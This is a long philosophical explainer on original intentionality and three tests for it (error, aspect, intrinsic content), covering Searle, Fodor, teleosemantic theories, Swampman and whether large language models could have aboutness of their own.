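# Original Intentionality: Error, Aspect and Intrinsic Content as Tests, and Whether Artificial Systems Could Meet Them

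## What are original intentionality and the three tests for it?

Intentionality is the property of being about something. A belief that the weather in Paris is dreary and a street map of Paris are both about Paris. The map is about Paris because people drew it and read it that way, but the belief seems to be about Paris whatever anyone makes of it. Philosophers call the kind of aboutness that the belief seems to have original intentionality. It is not clear whether a thermostat has states about anything at all, although people readily say that it "senses" the cold when it switches the heating on. Philosophers disagree about whether original intentionality really differs from the kind a map has, what would show that something has it, and whether a computer could have it.

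The word "intentionality" is misleading because it suggests doing things on purpose. An intention to catch a train has intentionality because it is about catching a train, but Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, treats intentions as just one example alongside beliefs and judgements.

Aboutness is also an unusual relation. *Intentionality* (Dennett and Haugeland, 1987) compares it with ordinary relations such as sitting next to somebody. You can want a two-ton diamond even if none exists, but you can't sit next to a person who doesn't exist. If Jones is the Mad Strangler, then sitting next to Jones means sitting next to the Mad Strangler, whatever you believe. But you can hope that Jones will marry your sister without hoping that the Mad Strangler will. And while a man can change seats and remain the same man, a belief about a frog cannot become a belief about a house and remain the same belief.

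### Content and vehicle

A representation has a content and a vehicle. The content is what it represents, which determines what would make it correct or, for a desire, satisfied. The vehicle is the physical or computational item that carries the content, such as ink on paper, a pattern of firing in a brain, or a row of numbers in a computer's memory. "It is raining" and "il pleut" are two vehicles with the same content. One vehicle can also carry different contents, as the letters g-i-f-t do in meaning a present in English and poison in German.

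The content of a representation is more than the thing it represents. Speaks adapts an example from the philosopher W. V. Quine. Every creature with a heart also happens to have kidneys, so "has a heart" and "has kidneys" pick out the same animals, but saying that Dolly the sheep has a heart is different from saying that she has kidneys. In a 1990 passage, John Haugeland, who did much to shape this debate, treated having intentionality and having content as the same thing. *Untangling the Know of Intentionality* quotes the passage and asks whether equating the two is justified. Most writers on the tests equate them, as Haugeland did.

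The distinction matters in practice for machines. An engineer can easily find the vehicles in a computer by listing every number in its memory, but that list does not include what, if anything, the numbers are about.

### Original, derived and as-if

The standard examples come from the American philosopher John Searle, who compares three remarks in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). They are that I am thirsty, that my lawn is thirsty, and that the French sentence "j'ai grand soif" means "I am very thirsty". If the first is true, there is a real state in me, a feeling that involves a desire to drink. Searle calls its intentionality intrinsic, where others say original. The second is a figure of speech, since the lawn is only in a condition in which a person would be thirsty. The third is literally true, and the French sentence has real intentionality, but it is derived. The sentence means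 what it does because French speakers use it that way, and the same string might have meant something else or nothing.

As-if intentionality is a manner of speaking about things that have no intentionality, not even a weak kind. Searle's example is water running downhill. We can say that the water "tries" to reach the bottom, "seeks" the line of least resistance and "calculates" the angle of the slope, but nobody means this literally. Searle argues that if such talk were enough to make a thing mental, everything would be mental, because everything behaves with some regularity. We would have to say, for example, that a dropped stone wants to reach the centre of the earth.

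That is a good argument against anyone who thinks that describing a thing as if it had a mind settles whether it has one. It does not establish which things have minds (Searle himself is unsure about grasshoppers and fleas), nor does it rule out the view of Daniel Dennett, his long-standing opponent on this question. Dennett ties the attribution of beliefs to whether it helps predict behavior. Treating a river as a reasoner adds nothing to the physics of water, while treating a chess program as wanting to win is often the quickest way to guess its next move. So Dennett can deny that rivers have minds without accepting that humans have a further, special kind of aboutness.

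The thermostat is harder to classify than the river because it falls under two headings. For Searle, "The thermostat perceives changes in the temperature" is as-if talk, like calling a lawn thirsty. But the number on its display is about the temperature in much the way a map is about a city, and Speaks counts the needle of a car's fuel gauge as a case of aboutness. Both can be right, because the display has derived intentionality, which comes from the people who built it for others to read, and the perceiving is a metaphor. Searle (1980) had already explained in *Minds, brains, and programs* that this kind of metaphor comes easily because our tools are extensions of our purposes, so we start talking as if the tools had those purposes themselves.

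One well-developed account of how sentences get their meaning from minds, which Speaks traces to Paul Grice among others, has two steps. First, what a speaker means by an utterance depends on the beliefs she intends her audience to form by recognising that intention. Second, what words mean in a community depends on what speakers there mean, or would mean, by using them. Critics reply that people also use language to think, with no audience, and that much ordinary talk happens without such elaborate intentions. Speaks reports wide, though far from universal, agreement that some explanation of language in terms of mind will work, even if this one does not.

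Bourget and Mendelovici, in *Is Intentionality a Relation?*, define derived intentionality broadly, as intentionality that depends on, or consists in, other instances of intentionality. A narrower definition requires that it depend on the interpretation, use or intentions of another thinker. Suppose a woman's standing belief about Paris gets its content from her own conscious thoughts about Paris. Her belief's intentionality is derived on the broad definition but original on the narrower one, because nobody else gave the belief its content. Here "original" has the narrower sense, which fits the usual worry that machines get their meaning from us.

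### Brentano, Searle and Haugeland

Medieval philosophers coined the term *intentionality* from the Latin *intendo*, to point or aim at. The philosopher and psychologist Franz Brentano revived it in 1874 to claim that every mental phenomenon is directed at an object and no physical phenomenon is. Speaks splits this into two claims, that everything mental has intentionality and that everything with intentionality is mental. Itches and throbbing pains look like counterexamples to the first, though a defender can reply that we feel a pain as being somewhere, so it may be about the part of the body where it hurts. The second looks less plausible, since words, maps and fuel gauges have intentionality and are plainly not mental states.

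The distinction between original and derived intentionality rescues the claim that only mental phenomena have intentionality. Words and maps are no longer counterexamples if the claim is narrowed to *original* intentionality. But its defenders then have to show that the aboutness of words and maps comes from minds.

Searle and Haugeland apply the contrast to computers. Searle's 1980 paper, the source of the Chinese Room thought experiment, argued that running a program is never by itself sufficient for intentionality. Haugeland starts with an encyclopedia, which contains information only because people made it for their own use. If its text is put into a computer that answers questions, a naive user may feel that there is somebody there, but the computer is still a tool. A chess computer has something closer to goals, and internal states that stand for positions on the board, yet it still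 seems natural to say that these derive from us. Dennett and Haugeland, who retell the example, call it a persuasive theme and "not really an argument", and they recommend giving up the intuition behind it. They are right at least that the example is not an argument, since it doesn't rule out a more elaborate machine having aboutness of its own.

Dennett later rejected original intentionality altogether. *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) identifies four claims in his essay "The Myth of Original Intentionality", including that humans have only derived intentionality and that there is no distinction between original and derived intentionality. These two claims are hard to reconcile, and the paper argues that Dennett's discussion does not establish any of the four for the contents of thoughts.

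### The three tests

If there is such a thing as original intentionality, one would like to be able to recognise it. Philosophers have proposed three tests:

- Error: the state can be wrong about what it represents.
- Aspect: the state presents its object in some ways and not in others.
- Intrinsic content: the state's meaning is its own.

The first two tests, error and aspect, come from two odd features of aboutness. A mind that can think about things that do not exist can also be wrong about the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consciousness and Intentionality* (2002) describes an approach that starts from this possibility of error. On this approach, a belief has conditions under which it is true, a perception has conditions under which it is accurate, and an intention has conditions under which it has been carried out. The test of aspect generalises the case of Jones and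 the Mad Strangler. The test of intrinsic content concerns the difference between the belief about Paris and the map.

A test for original intentionality can state a necessary condition or a sufficient one. Anything that fails a necessary condition lacks original intentionality, but meeting the condition doesn't prove that a thing has it. Searle treats "aspectual shape", his term for the fact that we always represent a thing under some aspects and not others, as necessary: "where there is no aspectual shape, there is no intentionality". Meeting a sufficient condition is enough for original intentionality. Anderson (2012), in *Machine Intentionality, the Moral Status of Machines, and the Composition Problem*, finds such a condition in the most popular theories of intentionality, which hold that a machine can have genuine intentional states if it has states with the right functional character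 and the right causal connections to the world. Anderson then applies the condition to a detailed description of a robot that seems to meet it.

A test may instead supply only evidence. Correct answers about Paris make it more likely that a system represents Paris, but a machine that looked up stored replies could give them too. Confusing necessary conditions, sufficient conditions and evidence leads to bad arguments both for and against original intentionality in machines. If the capacity for error is only necessary, a chatbot's mistakes do not show that it has thoughts. A machine that fails a test may still have original intentionality if the test is only sufficient.

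A system can pass one test without passing another. A fuel gauge stuck at "full" when the tank is empty is wrong, but only because its designers meant the needle to show the fuel level. Its correctness conditions (how the world must be for it to be accurate) therefore come from them. So the capacity for error cannot be a sufficient test of original intentionality unless its defender adds that the standard of correctness must not come from someone else.

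A map passes the test of error because it can show a river in the wrong place, but it is doubtful whether it passes the test of aspect. Speaks observes that "the thick blue line on my map represents the St. Joseph River" does not seem to change from true to false when we call the river something else, as sentences about beliefs can. The written sentence "The capital of France is crowded" passes both tests, since it can be false and it presents Paris as the capital of France rather than as the city with the Eiffel Tower. It fails the test of intrinsic content because its meaning comes from the people who speak English.

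The test of intrinsic content needs a warning about words. Writers often use "original" and "intrinsic" as synonyms, and they are not. Searle stipulates that by "intrinsic" he means only the real thing, as opposed to the as-if and the derived. In common speech, as he admits, the word contrasts with "relational": the moon has its mass intrinsically, but it is a satellite only relative to the earth. Now take a thought about water, and suppose that it is about water partly because of the thinker's dealings with actual water. Its content depends on a relation, so in the common sense it is not intrinsic. No other thinker lent it that content, so it is original. If "intrinsic" means no more than "original", the test just repeats the question. If it means "non-relational", the test is a substantial demand, and a good many human thoughts might fail it. (Searle escapes the difficulty, since he does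 not believe in contents that essentially involve things outside the mind.)

### Large language models

The artificial systems most in dispute are large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) describes how developers make one. They split a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and train the network to estimate the probability of each possible next token given the ones before it, P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). Training makes many small adjustments to the network's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections, to reduce the error in these estimates. When the trained network processes a text, it turns each token into a row of numbers and revises the row layer by layer using the other tokens, so that the numbers for "it", for example, reflect what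 "it" refers to. These temporary numbers are the model's internal activations. To produce text, the network picks a likely next token, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. Developers then train the network further on sample conversations and on responses that people have ranked, to make the preferred kinds of answer more likely. They may also reward success at tasks that software can check, such as writing code that works. They can also run the model as an agent with tools, in which case software carries out the commands in its output, such as a web search or a change to a file, and feeds the results back as more text.

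The argument that an LLM cannot mean anything by its words because it only predicts them commits what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. The argument leaves out the later training, and it treats the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does. Rejecting it gives no reason to think that LLMs do mean something by their words. The text an LLM produces has at least the meaning that "j'ai grand soif" has, because it is in a language that people use. Whether the LLM's activations are about anything is a separate question, as is whether any aboutness they have comes from us.

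## Why must a genuine representation be able to be wrong?

A belief that today is sunny is true if today is sunny and false otherwise. If no weather could make it false, it would be hard to see how it was about the weather. Many philosophers generalise from cases like this. They regard the ability to misrepresent as essential to genuine representation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), which cites Paul Grice in particular.

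A state with content sets a condition that the world must meet for the state to be correct. Any such condition rules something out, so it must be possible for the world not to meet it. A state that could never be mistaken therefore sets no condition and has no content.

The claim that every genuine representation must be able to be wrong is a bit too strong. The belief that 2 + 2 = 4 has content and cannot be false, and an omniscient god would have beliefs about the weather without any risk of error. A defender can answer the first case by pointing out that the same concepts can form a false belief, such as that 2 + 2 = 5. In the second case, the god's belief that it is sunny is true because the sun is shining, not because the god believes it. So what would make the belief correct is distinct from whether the god has it, even if the god never has a false belief. The argument seems to support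 only this distinction, and with it the conclusion that a state's content can't be fixed simply by whatever causes the state. In creatures that are not omniscient, the distinction shows up as the possibility of error.

Smoke carries information about fire, but it can't misrepresent fire. Grice called this natural meaning, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains that it never generates falsity. If smoke in a forest naturally means fire, there must be a fire. If the "smoke" turns out to be mist, we conclude that it never meant fire and that the mistake was ours. Similarly, Colleen's spots mean measles only if she has measles, while the sentence "Colleen has measles" means that she has measles whether or not she does. Like the sentence, a thought keeps its meaning when it is false, but nobody seems to have given it that meaning. So a theory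 of original intentionality has to explain how a state gets from carrying information to having a content that may be false, without relying on anyone who already has thoughts.

### The disjunction problem

Suppose a pattern of firing in a woman's brain, H, is about horses because horses cause it. Over a year H occurs 100 times, 95 times when there is a horse in front of her and 5 times when there is a cow in the dark. We want to say that H means "horse" and that she made five mistakes, but H could equally well mean "horse or cow in the dark", in which case she made none.

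The same move is available for anything else that sets H off. If next year a donkey in fog does it, we can add donkeys in fog to the list. If a state represents whatever causes it, then each apparent mistake becomes one more thing that the state correctly represents, and error is impossible. Jerry Fodor named this the disjunction problem, because the unwanted contents have the form "this or that". (Saul Kripke's rule-following argument, about what makes someone's past uses of a word fit one rule rather than another, is a relative of it.)

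Counting the causes of H doesn't settle what H means. Horses caused it in 95 of the 100 cases, but animals caused it in all 100, so counting favours "animal" over "horse". The proportions also depend on where the woman lives and when she goes out. If she became a nightwatchman on a dairy farm, cows might cause H 95 times in 100, and we would think that she had started making a lot of mistakes, not that H had come to mean "cow in the dark".

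Even if nobody ever misidentified an animal, the problem would remain. Boghossian, in *Naturalizing Content*, points out that thoughts also cause other thoughts. A thought about platypuses may lead, without any error, to a thought about cows, yet a simple causal theory implies that the second thought means "cow or platypus-thought". A dose of LSD or a well-placed electrode could produce H too. And when the woman does see a horse, the horse affects H through a pattern of light on her retina, so the theory has to explain why H does not mean the pattern of light. A causal theory needs a way to pick out, among all the causes of a state, the one that fixes its content. It can't specify that cause as the one the state is about, because the theory is supposed to explain what makes the state about one thing rather than another.

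### Learning periods and asymmetric dependence

In 1981 Fred Dretske proposed that learning fixes the content. A teacher might show the woman horses in good light, along with cows, donkeys and stuffed horses, and correct her until only horses produce H. Once the training ends, H means "horse". The five cows in the dark come later, so the H's they produce count as mistakes.

Fodor objected that learning has no clear end. Children use a word rightly and wrongly for a long time before they settle on its correct use, if they ever do. His more serious objection concerns what would have happened in other circumstances. Suppose there were 200 lessons, all in daylight. If the teacher had led in a cow on a dark evening before the last lesson, the cow would have produced H. So we might just as well say that the woman learned to respond to horses or to cows in the dark, and that no such cow turned up.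 Replying that the teacher was teaching her "horse" appeals to the teacher's intentions, which are already about horses. H would then get its content from another thinker, so its intentionality would be derived.

The objection also applies to any theory that defines a state's content as whatever causes the state in special conditions, such as good light and a short distance. Fodor asks why a state that means "horse" in good light should still mean "horse" in bad light. It might mean "horse or cow" there instead.

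Fodor's own theory does without special conditions and looks at how the causal links depend on one another. Cows in the dark cause H only because people mistake them for horses, and horses cause H. Suppose that horses stopped causing H. The cows would stop causing it too, and the count would fall from 100 to 0. Now suppose that the woman's night vision improved, so that cows stopped causing H. The horses would still do so, and 95 occurrences would remain. The link from cows depends on the link from horses and not the reverse, which is why Fodor calls this asymmetric dependence. More exactly, a state means X if:

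- it is a law that Xs cause the state;
- whenever something other than an X causes the state, its power to do so depends on the power of Xs to do so, and not the other way round;
- the dependence holds at a single time, so that breaking the link from Xs would at once break the others.

The third condition is meant to exclude cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell made the dogs salivate only because food had done so earlier, but their salivating was not a thought about food.

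The main objection is that such a dependence is hard to explain unless the state already means "horse". H is a set of chemical events in neurons, and many things should be able to produce those events independently of horses. An electrode certainly could, which breaks the second condition. If we ask why cows can produce H only because horses can, the natural answer is that H means "horse" and the woman mistakes the cow for a horse. That answer assumes the content that the theory is supposed to explain.

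If Fodor instead explained the dependence by optics, saying that cows in the dark look like horses, then the links from horses and from cows to H would both depend on that look, and H would seem to mean "thing with a horsey look". Fodor replies that there is no fixed list of looks, and Boghossian grants this for the sake of argument. Given suitable background beliefs, even a smell or a sound can make someone think of a cow, so cows are the only definite thing the link can depend on.

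Boghossian also objects that Fodor's theory mishandles substances people can't distinguish. Imagine that our lakes contain traces of a substance, ABC, which differs from H₂O only in ways that would show up in gravity as strong as that inside a black hole. The word "water" names the kind of stuff that most of our samples belong to, so ABC is an impurity in water, much as iron pyrites is an impurity among samples of gold. But in any circumstances people could survive, H₂O and ABC would either both cause thoughts of water or both fail to. Neither causal link therefore depends asymmetrically on the other, and the theory wrongly makes ABC part of what we mean by "water". Fodor added a requirement that a thought can be about something only if that thing has actually caused it. This would exclude ABC if it existed only on Pluto, but it does not exclude traces in our own lakes, and the requirement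 makes it harder to explain how we think about unicorns.

### A standard from biology

Fodor and the early Dretske tried to base the standard of correctness on what causes a state, or would cause it. Dretske later turned to teleosemantics, a family of theories that base the standard on biological function.

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its function. On the usual account, a trait has the function of doing whatever its predecessors did that led natural selection to favour it. Ancestors with pumping hearts had more descendants, and the noise did nothing for them. A damaged heart still has the function of pumping even if it can't pump, because damage does not change its ancestry. So functions supply what the simple causal theory lacked, a standard that stays put when performance changes. It is a modest sort of standard. Teleosemanticists regard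 statements about functions as plain descriptions, and they do not think a failing heart has broken any rule it ought to have followed. What matters for original intentionality is that the function does not come from anyone's intentions, as the function of a fuel gauge does. (Most teleosemanticists also recognise functions that come from learning or from cultural selection.)

In 1986, Dretske proposed that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. A state indicates a horse only if there is a horse and, given certain background conditions, the probability of a horse given the state is one. The probability of a horse given H is only 0.95, so H does not indicate horses unless good light is among the background conditions. A state cannot indicate a horse that isn't there, but it can have the function of indicating horses and fail to do so, which would be misrepresentation.

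He tested the idea on the example of ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets pull them towards magnetic north and so downwards, into sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them upwards to their death. Whether this is a natural case of error depends on how we describe the magnets' function. They have misled the bacteria if their function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, but they have worked perfectly if it is to indicate local magnetic north. Natural selection does not settle which description is right, because the bacteria found the sediment by finding north.

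Dretske concluded that the bacteria were not a clear case of error, and proposed that a creature can represent a thing only if it can learn indefinitely many new ways of detecting it. There would then be no fixed list of nearer causes, such as magnetic fields, that the creature's states could be about instead of the thing itself. This requirement seems to rule out error in innate perception, and Dretske later dropped it as a general condition. In *Indication and adaptation*, Godfrey-Smith (1992) argues that even Dretske's later combination of correlation and function is not enough for representation, although he thinks some of its faults point to a better theory.

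Ruth Millikan starts from how organisms use a signal. When a beaver senses danger, it splashes the water with its tail, and other beavers dive for cover. The splashing beaver is the signal's producer, and the diving beavers are its consumers. Diving uses energy, and it helped the beavers' ancestors only when danger was nearby. So the splash means that there is danger at that place and time, because that condition explains how responding to splashes helped. In a frog or a human, the producer and the consumer may both be parts of one animal, such as a visual system and the mechanisms that move the limbs.

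Signals of this kind come in families, with a rule that connects the whole family to the world. The location of a beaver's splash in the pond, for example, corresponds to the location of the danger. The honey bee's dance has a richer rule. The length and direction of one part of the dance correspond to the distance and direction of nectar, so a dance can be slightly wrong or very wrong. Millikan's account also improves on counting causes because it doesn't require a signal to be right most of the time. If 95 splashes in 100 are false alarms, the splash can still mean danger as long as the other 5 save enough beavers.

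Karen Neander looks instead at the system that produces the representation. A visual system may have the function of going into a certain state when something red is in front of it, because ancestral systems did so and natural selection favoured them for it. The state then means that something red is present. Ancestral systems also had to respond to patterns of light, since light reaches the eye before the brain responds. Neander adds that they responded to the light as a means of responding to red things, and not the reverse, so the state is about the red thing rather than the light.

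### What does the frog's state mean?

A northern leopard frog shoots out its tongue when a small dark object moves through its visual field. The object is usually a fly, but the frog will also snap at an air-gun pellet. Some state in the frog's brain connects what it sees with the snap. Philosophers have argued for decades about what that state represents, and the two approaches give different answers.

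For Millikan, the frog's state means that there is frog food at a certain place. The mechanism that works the tongue has the function of feeding the frog, and it did so in the past only when there was food there. A frog that snaps at a pellet therefore misrepresents it as food, even though its eyes and brain are working normally. For Neander, the state means only that something small, dark and moving is there. The frog's visual system can't detect nutritional value, and selection can't have favoured a sensitivity that no frog had. So the frog represents the pellet correctly, even though the pellet isn't food. On her view a frog can still be wrong. For example, a frog with damage to the thalamus may try to catch an experimenter's hand or its own limbs. Manolo Martínez offers a third answer, that the state represents the natural kind whose members tend to have all these features, which is more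 or less "fly".

| What the state means | A fly | A small edible beetle | A pellet | An experimenter's hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frog food (Millikan) | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| Fly (Martínez) | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Small, dark, moving thing (Neander) | right | right | right | wrong |

Neander objects that Millikan's method produces contents that are far too specific. Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, quotes her example of a male hoverfly chasing a mate. Only chases after fertile females that survived long enough to lay eggs contributed to later generations. So a male who chases an infertile female, or one that a bat is about to eat, seems to have misrepresented her. Millikan replies that the producer must also be able to detect what a signal represents, and that nothing reaching the fly's eye carries information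 about bats in the near future. Martínez disputes this because he thinks producers often can detect such specific conditions, in the relevant sense of "detect".

Neander's reading has the opposite fault. Almost anything that makes a healthy frog snap is small, dark and moving, so on her reading healthy frogs are hardly ever wrong. This is uncomfortably like saying that H means "horse or cow in the dark". Neander accepts that healthy frogs rarely err, because she finds it strange to say an animal is wrong when its visual system is doing exactly what it evolved to do. People often make mistakes without any malfunction, but she attributes these to learning and inference, which can reach false conclusions by sound methods. She also argues that the contents she assigns fit the science of vision, whose standard explanations start with the surface features of objects and only later reach deeper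 properties, such as being edible.

Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu makes her side more attractive. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state caused by red things. These kimu enjoy the state, so they climb a hill every morning to look at the red sunrise. Their predators, the snorf, hunt in the valley at dawn, so the climbers survive and the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are no snorf about, because the absence of snorf is what made responding to the state useful. But a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and it will walk into a crowd of them if someone plants a red flag there. Millikan accepts the consequence. She replies that we have to distinguish the properties that cause a state from those it represents, or else no animal could represent anything as nourishing, because nourishment is invisible. That is a fair point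 about food, which the animal eats, but it is less persuasive about snorf, which a kimu may never have seen.

Fodor thought the frog example showed that functions can't determine content at all. If flies and small dark moving things always occur together in the frog's pond, a mechanism that is good at catching one is equally good at catching the other, and we can describe its function either way. Neander's and Millikan's theories each give a definite answer, but their answers differ, and Bergman notes that the two sides also disagree about which answer a good theory should give.

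Bergman therefore proposes that the frog's state has no single content. Frogs track small dark moving things in order to catch flies, and they catch flies in order to get food. Each description belongs to the full explanation of why frogs with this mechanism did well. Choosing one means weighing how often the content is true against how useful it is to the frog when true. If 80 of every 100 small dark moving things are food, then "small, dark, moving thing" is true every time and "food" only 80 times, but a true report of food is more useful. Bergman thinks this looseness is tolerable because vague words like "bald" also lack a sharp meaning, and nobody concludes that they mean nothing. He also argues that human beliefs need not be loose in the same way, because they are connected by inference.

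He argues that the indeterminacy is real, and not just tolerable, because the best explanation of philosophers' disagreement about what the frog represents may be that there is no fact for them to agree on. This argument seems weaker than the comparison with vagueness, since the disagreement might only show that our hunches about frogs are poor evidence. And Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, concludes that vagueness is most likely a different kind of phenomenon, although he still defends theories that leave some contents open. He stresses that a state can have several candidate contents while a great many others remain excluded.

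A state can be definitely mistaken without having a definite content, so this indeterminacy matters less for the test of error than one might expect. If the frog's state has no single content, there is no definite answer to whether the frog is wrong about the pellet. But when a damaged frog snaps at a hand, every content in the table is false, so the frog is wrong whichever one we choose.

### Swampman

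Teleosemantics makes content depend on a history of success, so it has trouble with representations that have a history of failure or no history at all. *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation* (Mendelovici 2012) argues that the theories of Dretske, Fodor and Millikan have difficulty allowing for the first case. For example, it may be that nothing is coloured in the way our experience presents it. Our colour experiences would then always be wrong, and wrong in the same way. A teleosemanticist can reply that an experience of red represents whatever property of surfaces our visual system evolved to detect, so the experience is usually right. But it is odd for a theory of content to rule out in advance that colour is an illusion.

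Donald Davidson imagined a creature with no history. Suppose that particles collide by chance in a swamp and form an exact physical copy of Davidson. This copy, Swampman, goes home and talks to Davidson's friends, who notice no difference. But he did not evolve and has learned nothing. On the usual teleosemantic account, his eyes and brain therefore have no functions, so his brain states have no contents and he can't be wrong about anything, even the weather. Many people find this so implausible that they reject teleosemantics.

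One response is to change the account of functions. Bence Nanay ties a trait's function to what would contribute to the organism's fitness, regardless of the trait's history, so on his view Swampman's eyes can have a function as soon as he exists. Critics have heavily attacked this view as an account of functions.

Millikan and Neander maintain that beliefs depend on history, and they reject the intuition that Swampman has beliefs. In 1700 people might have thought that there could be water that wasn't H₂O. They were wrong, because water is H₂O, but a person can use the word "water" without knowing this. Likewise, they argue, we can recognise beliefs without knowing that beliefs depend on history. David Papineau uses the comparison with science differently. He allows that Swampman might have beliefs but thinks this doesn't matter, because teleosemantics is a theory of what intentional states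 are in the actual world, where there are no swampmen. Peter Schulte objects that this concedes too much. Teleosemantics was meant to explain what being a belief consists in, and if there could be beliefs without selected functions, then being a belief doesn't consist in having such a function.

Dretske tried to produce a contrary intuition with a car. Suppose a whirlwind assembles an exact copy of his Toyota Tercel. The copy has something that looks like a fuel gauge, but nothing gave that part the function of indicating fuel, so it does not represent how much fuel is in the tank. Dretske hopes we will agree and then draw the same conclusion about Swampman. I don't think the second conclusion safely follows from the first.

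The gauge in a real car has only derived intentionality, so a gauge without makers represents nothing. We can infer little from this about a creature whose intentionality, if it has any, is original.

*Teleosemantics and Swampman* combines these strategies. Swampman has never met Davidson's mother, and most philosophers agree that he therefore has no thoughts about her in particular. The paper extends this to all his concepts, on the theory that the brain builds models of the world from things it has encountered, as a machine might cast a scale model from an original. Swampman's brain happens to match the world but has never copied anything. It is still useful to describe him as expecting to find his mother behind the door, because the match explains why his behaviour succeeds. But if Davidson and Swampman both woke up on a planet slightly different from the earth, we could easily tell which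 of Davidson's judgements were false. The paper argues that we would have no reason to say that Swampman had a false picture of this planet rather than a true picture of another one.

That may be too strong. Suppose Swampman takes a cow in the dark for a horse, fetches a lamp and changes his mind. His correction gives some reason to say that he was wrong at first. A teleosemanticist would ask what makes the second verdict authoritative, which is the disjunction problem again. But it is no longer obvious that the answer must appeal to a history.

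Consciousness adds another difficulty. If Swampman has the same brain as Davidson, he presumably has the same sensations. If he has a sensation of red, it presumably seems to him that something is red, which sounds like a state with content. Dretske denied that an identical brain guarantees identical consciousness, while Neander and Papineau allow that a creature could be conscious without having genuine intentional states.

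### Targeting, malfunction and falsehood

Some critics, most famously Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, accept everything that teleosemanticists claim about functions but deny that it amounts to content. Abramova and Villalobos (2015), in *The Apparent (Ur-)Intentionality of Living Beings and the Game of Content*, describe a version of this view that Hutto developed with Glenda Satne. Hutto and Satne hold that natural selection explains why organisms target some things in their surroundings and not others. They call this targeting "Ur-intentionality" and hold that it involves no content. On their view, the frog is directed at flies but doesn't represent the world as being any particular way, so nothing in it is true or false.

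Their reason is that an explanation by selection stays true when we swap one correct description of a thing for another. If the frog's ancestors survived by eating flies, and the flies were small dark moving things, then they survived by eating small dark moving things. We can learn from history which objects frogs have targeted, but not what a frog takes them to be. Hutto thinks that taking a thing to be something in particular arises only in creatures with practices of ascribing thoughts to one another.

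*Radicalizing Enactivism?*, a reply to Hutto and Myin, treats this as a dispute about a word. Cognitive scientists call the states that Dretske and Millikan describe representations, and the paper offers to call them "schmepresentations" if Hutto and Myin dislike that. This is a fair reply in the beaver's case. When a beaver splashes and there is no danger, the signal fails to meet a condition set by its history, and calling that failure falsehood changes nothing about the alarm system. But the objection also raises a question about aspect, which is what a frog takes a fly to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that teleosemanticists generally offer theories of what a state refers to, not of how it presents it. A state could therefore pass the test of error, as they understand it, and still fail the test of aspect.

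Abramova and Villalobos think that even targeting is something we read into organisms. A metal bowl reacts with moisture and oxygen but not with other things, and it remains a bowl while it rusts. A candle flame keeps itself going by drawing in what it needs. If selective response is enough for Ur-intentionality, they ask, why don't bowls and flames have it? A teleosemanticist can answer that there is no line of ancestral bowls whose rusting explains why there are bowls today. This excludes bowls and flames, but Millikan's theory still arguably implies that every living thing has representations. Tyler Burge objects that attributing them to bacteria and plants explains nothing that biology doesn't already explain. Schulte responds by requiring that a sensory system be able to compensate for changing conditions, for instance by registering an object as the same size at different distances.

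John Haugeland objects that biology can allow for malfunction but not for mistakes. Toribio (2008), in *Normativity*, quotes his example of a bird species that evolved among butterflies, where most of the yellow ones were poisonous and most of the others were not. The birds developed a mechanism for detecting and avoiding yellow butterflies. If a healthy bird in good light rejects a rare yellow butterfly that is harmless, Haugeland sees no grounds for saying that the bird mistook it for a poisonous one, because nothing has malfunctioned and the response can mean only whatever normally causes it in healthy birds.

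This case raises the same problem as the frog, and whether Haugeland is right depends on which theory is right about the frog. Neander's theory suggests that the bird's state means "yellow", in which case the bird has made no mistake, while Millikan's suggests that it means "poisonous", in which case a healthy bird is wrong about this butterfly. Haugeland in effect assumes that the content must be whatever triggers the response, which Millikan denies. Even on Neander's theory, error does not require damage, since an illusion of colour contrast can make a healthy visual system respond to something that is not red as if it were.

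Toribio also thinks the bird makes a mistake. She compares it to someone who falls on the steps outside her house because an optical illusion makes her see ten steps when there are twelve. The person's eyes and brain are working as they should, but she has misrepresented the steps. Toribio calls this "mindless misrepresentation" and accepts that teleosemantics can explain it.

She thinks it can't explain the sort of error a thinker is responsible for. Joe, a trained logician, knows that London is larger than Paris and has just learned from a reliable source that Paris is larger than St. Louis. He then asserts that St. Louis is larger than London. His assertion would be false even if he never went near any of these cities and it never affected anything he did. We can ask Joe for his reasons, and he can see for himself where his reasoning went wrong. He should have done better, and it makes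 no sense to say that of the bird.

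## Must a thinker answer to norms as well as be capable of error?

Joe the logician may just be a more sophisticated thinker than the bird. But some philosophers hold that only Joe is a thinker, because nothing has thoughts unless it answers to norms, which are standards for what one ought to do or believe. If they are right, a machine could pass the test of error without having any original intentionality.

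In this debate, "normativity" is used for two different claims. The first is that contents have correctness conditions, so the word "green", for example, applies correctly to grass and incorrectly to ripe tomatoes. Nearly everybody accepts this. The second, which is much more controversial, is that having a content places the thinker under an obligation, so anyone who means green by "green" ought to use the word in certain ways. Only the second claim might exclude animals and machines.

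### Plus and quus

The dispute goes back to an argument in Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein. Suppose a woman has never added numbers as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, quus. The quus of two numbers is their sum if both are smaller than 57, and 5 otherwise. If she meant quus, she should answer 5 to keep using the word as she did before.

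Her past answers don't show which function she meant, because every sum she has done fits both. For example, 20 plus 30 and 20 quus 30 are both 50. She may remember learning to add by counting out two heaps of marbles and then counting them together, but the sceptic can say that by "count" she meant something that agrees with counting only for small heaps.

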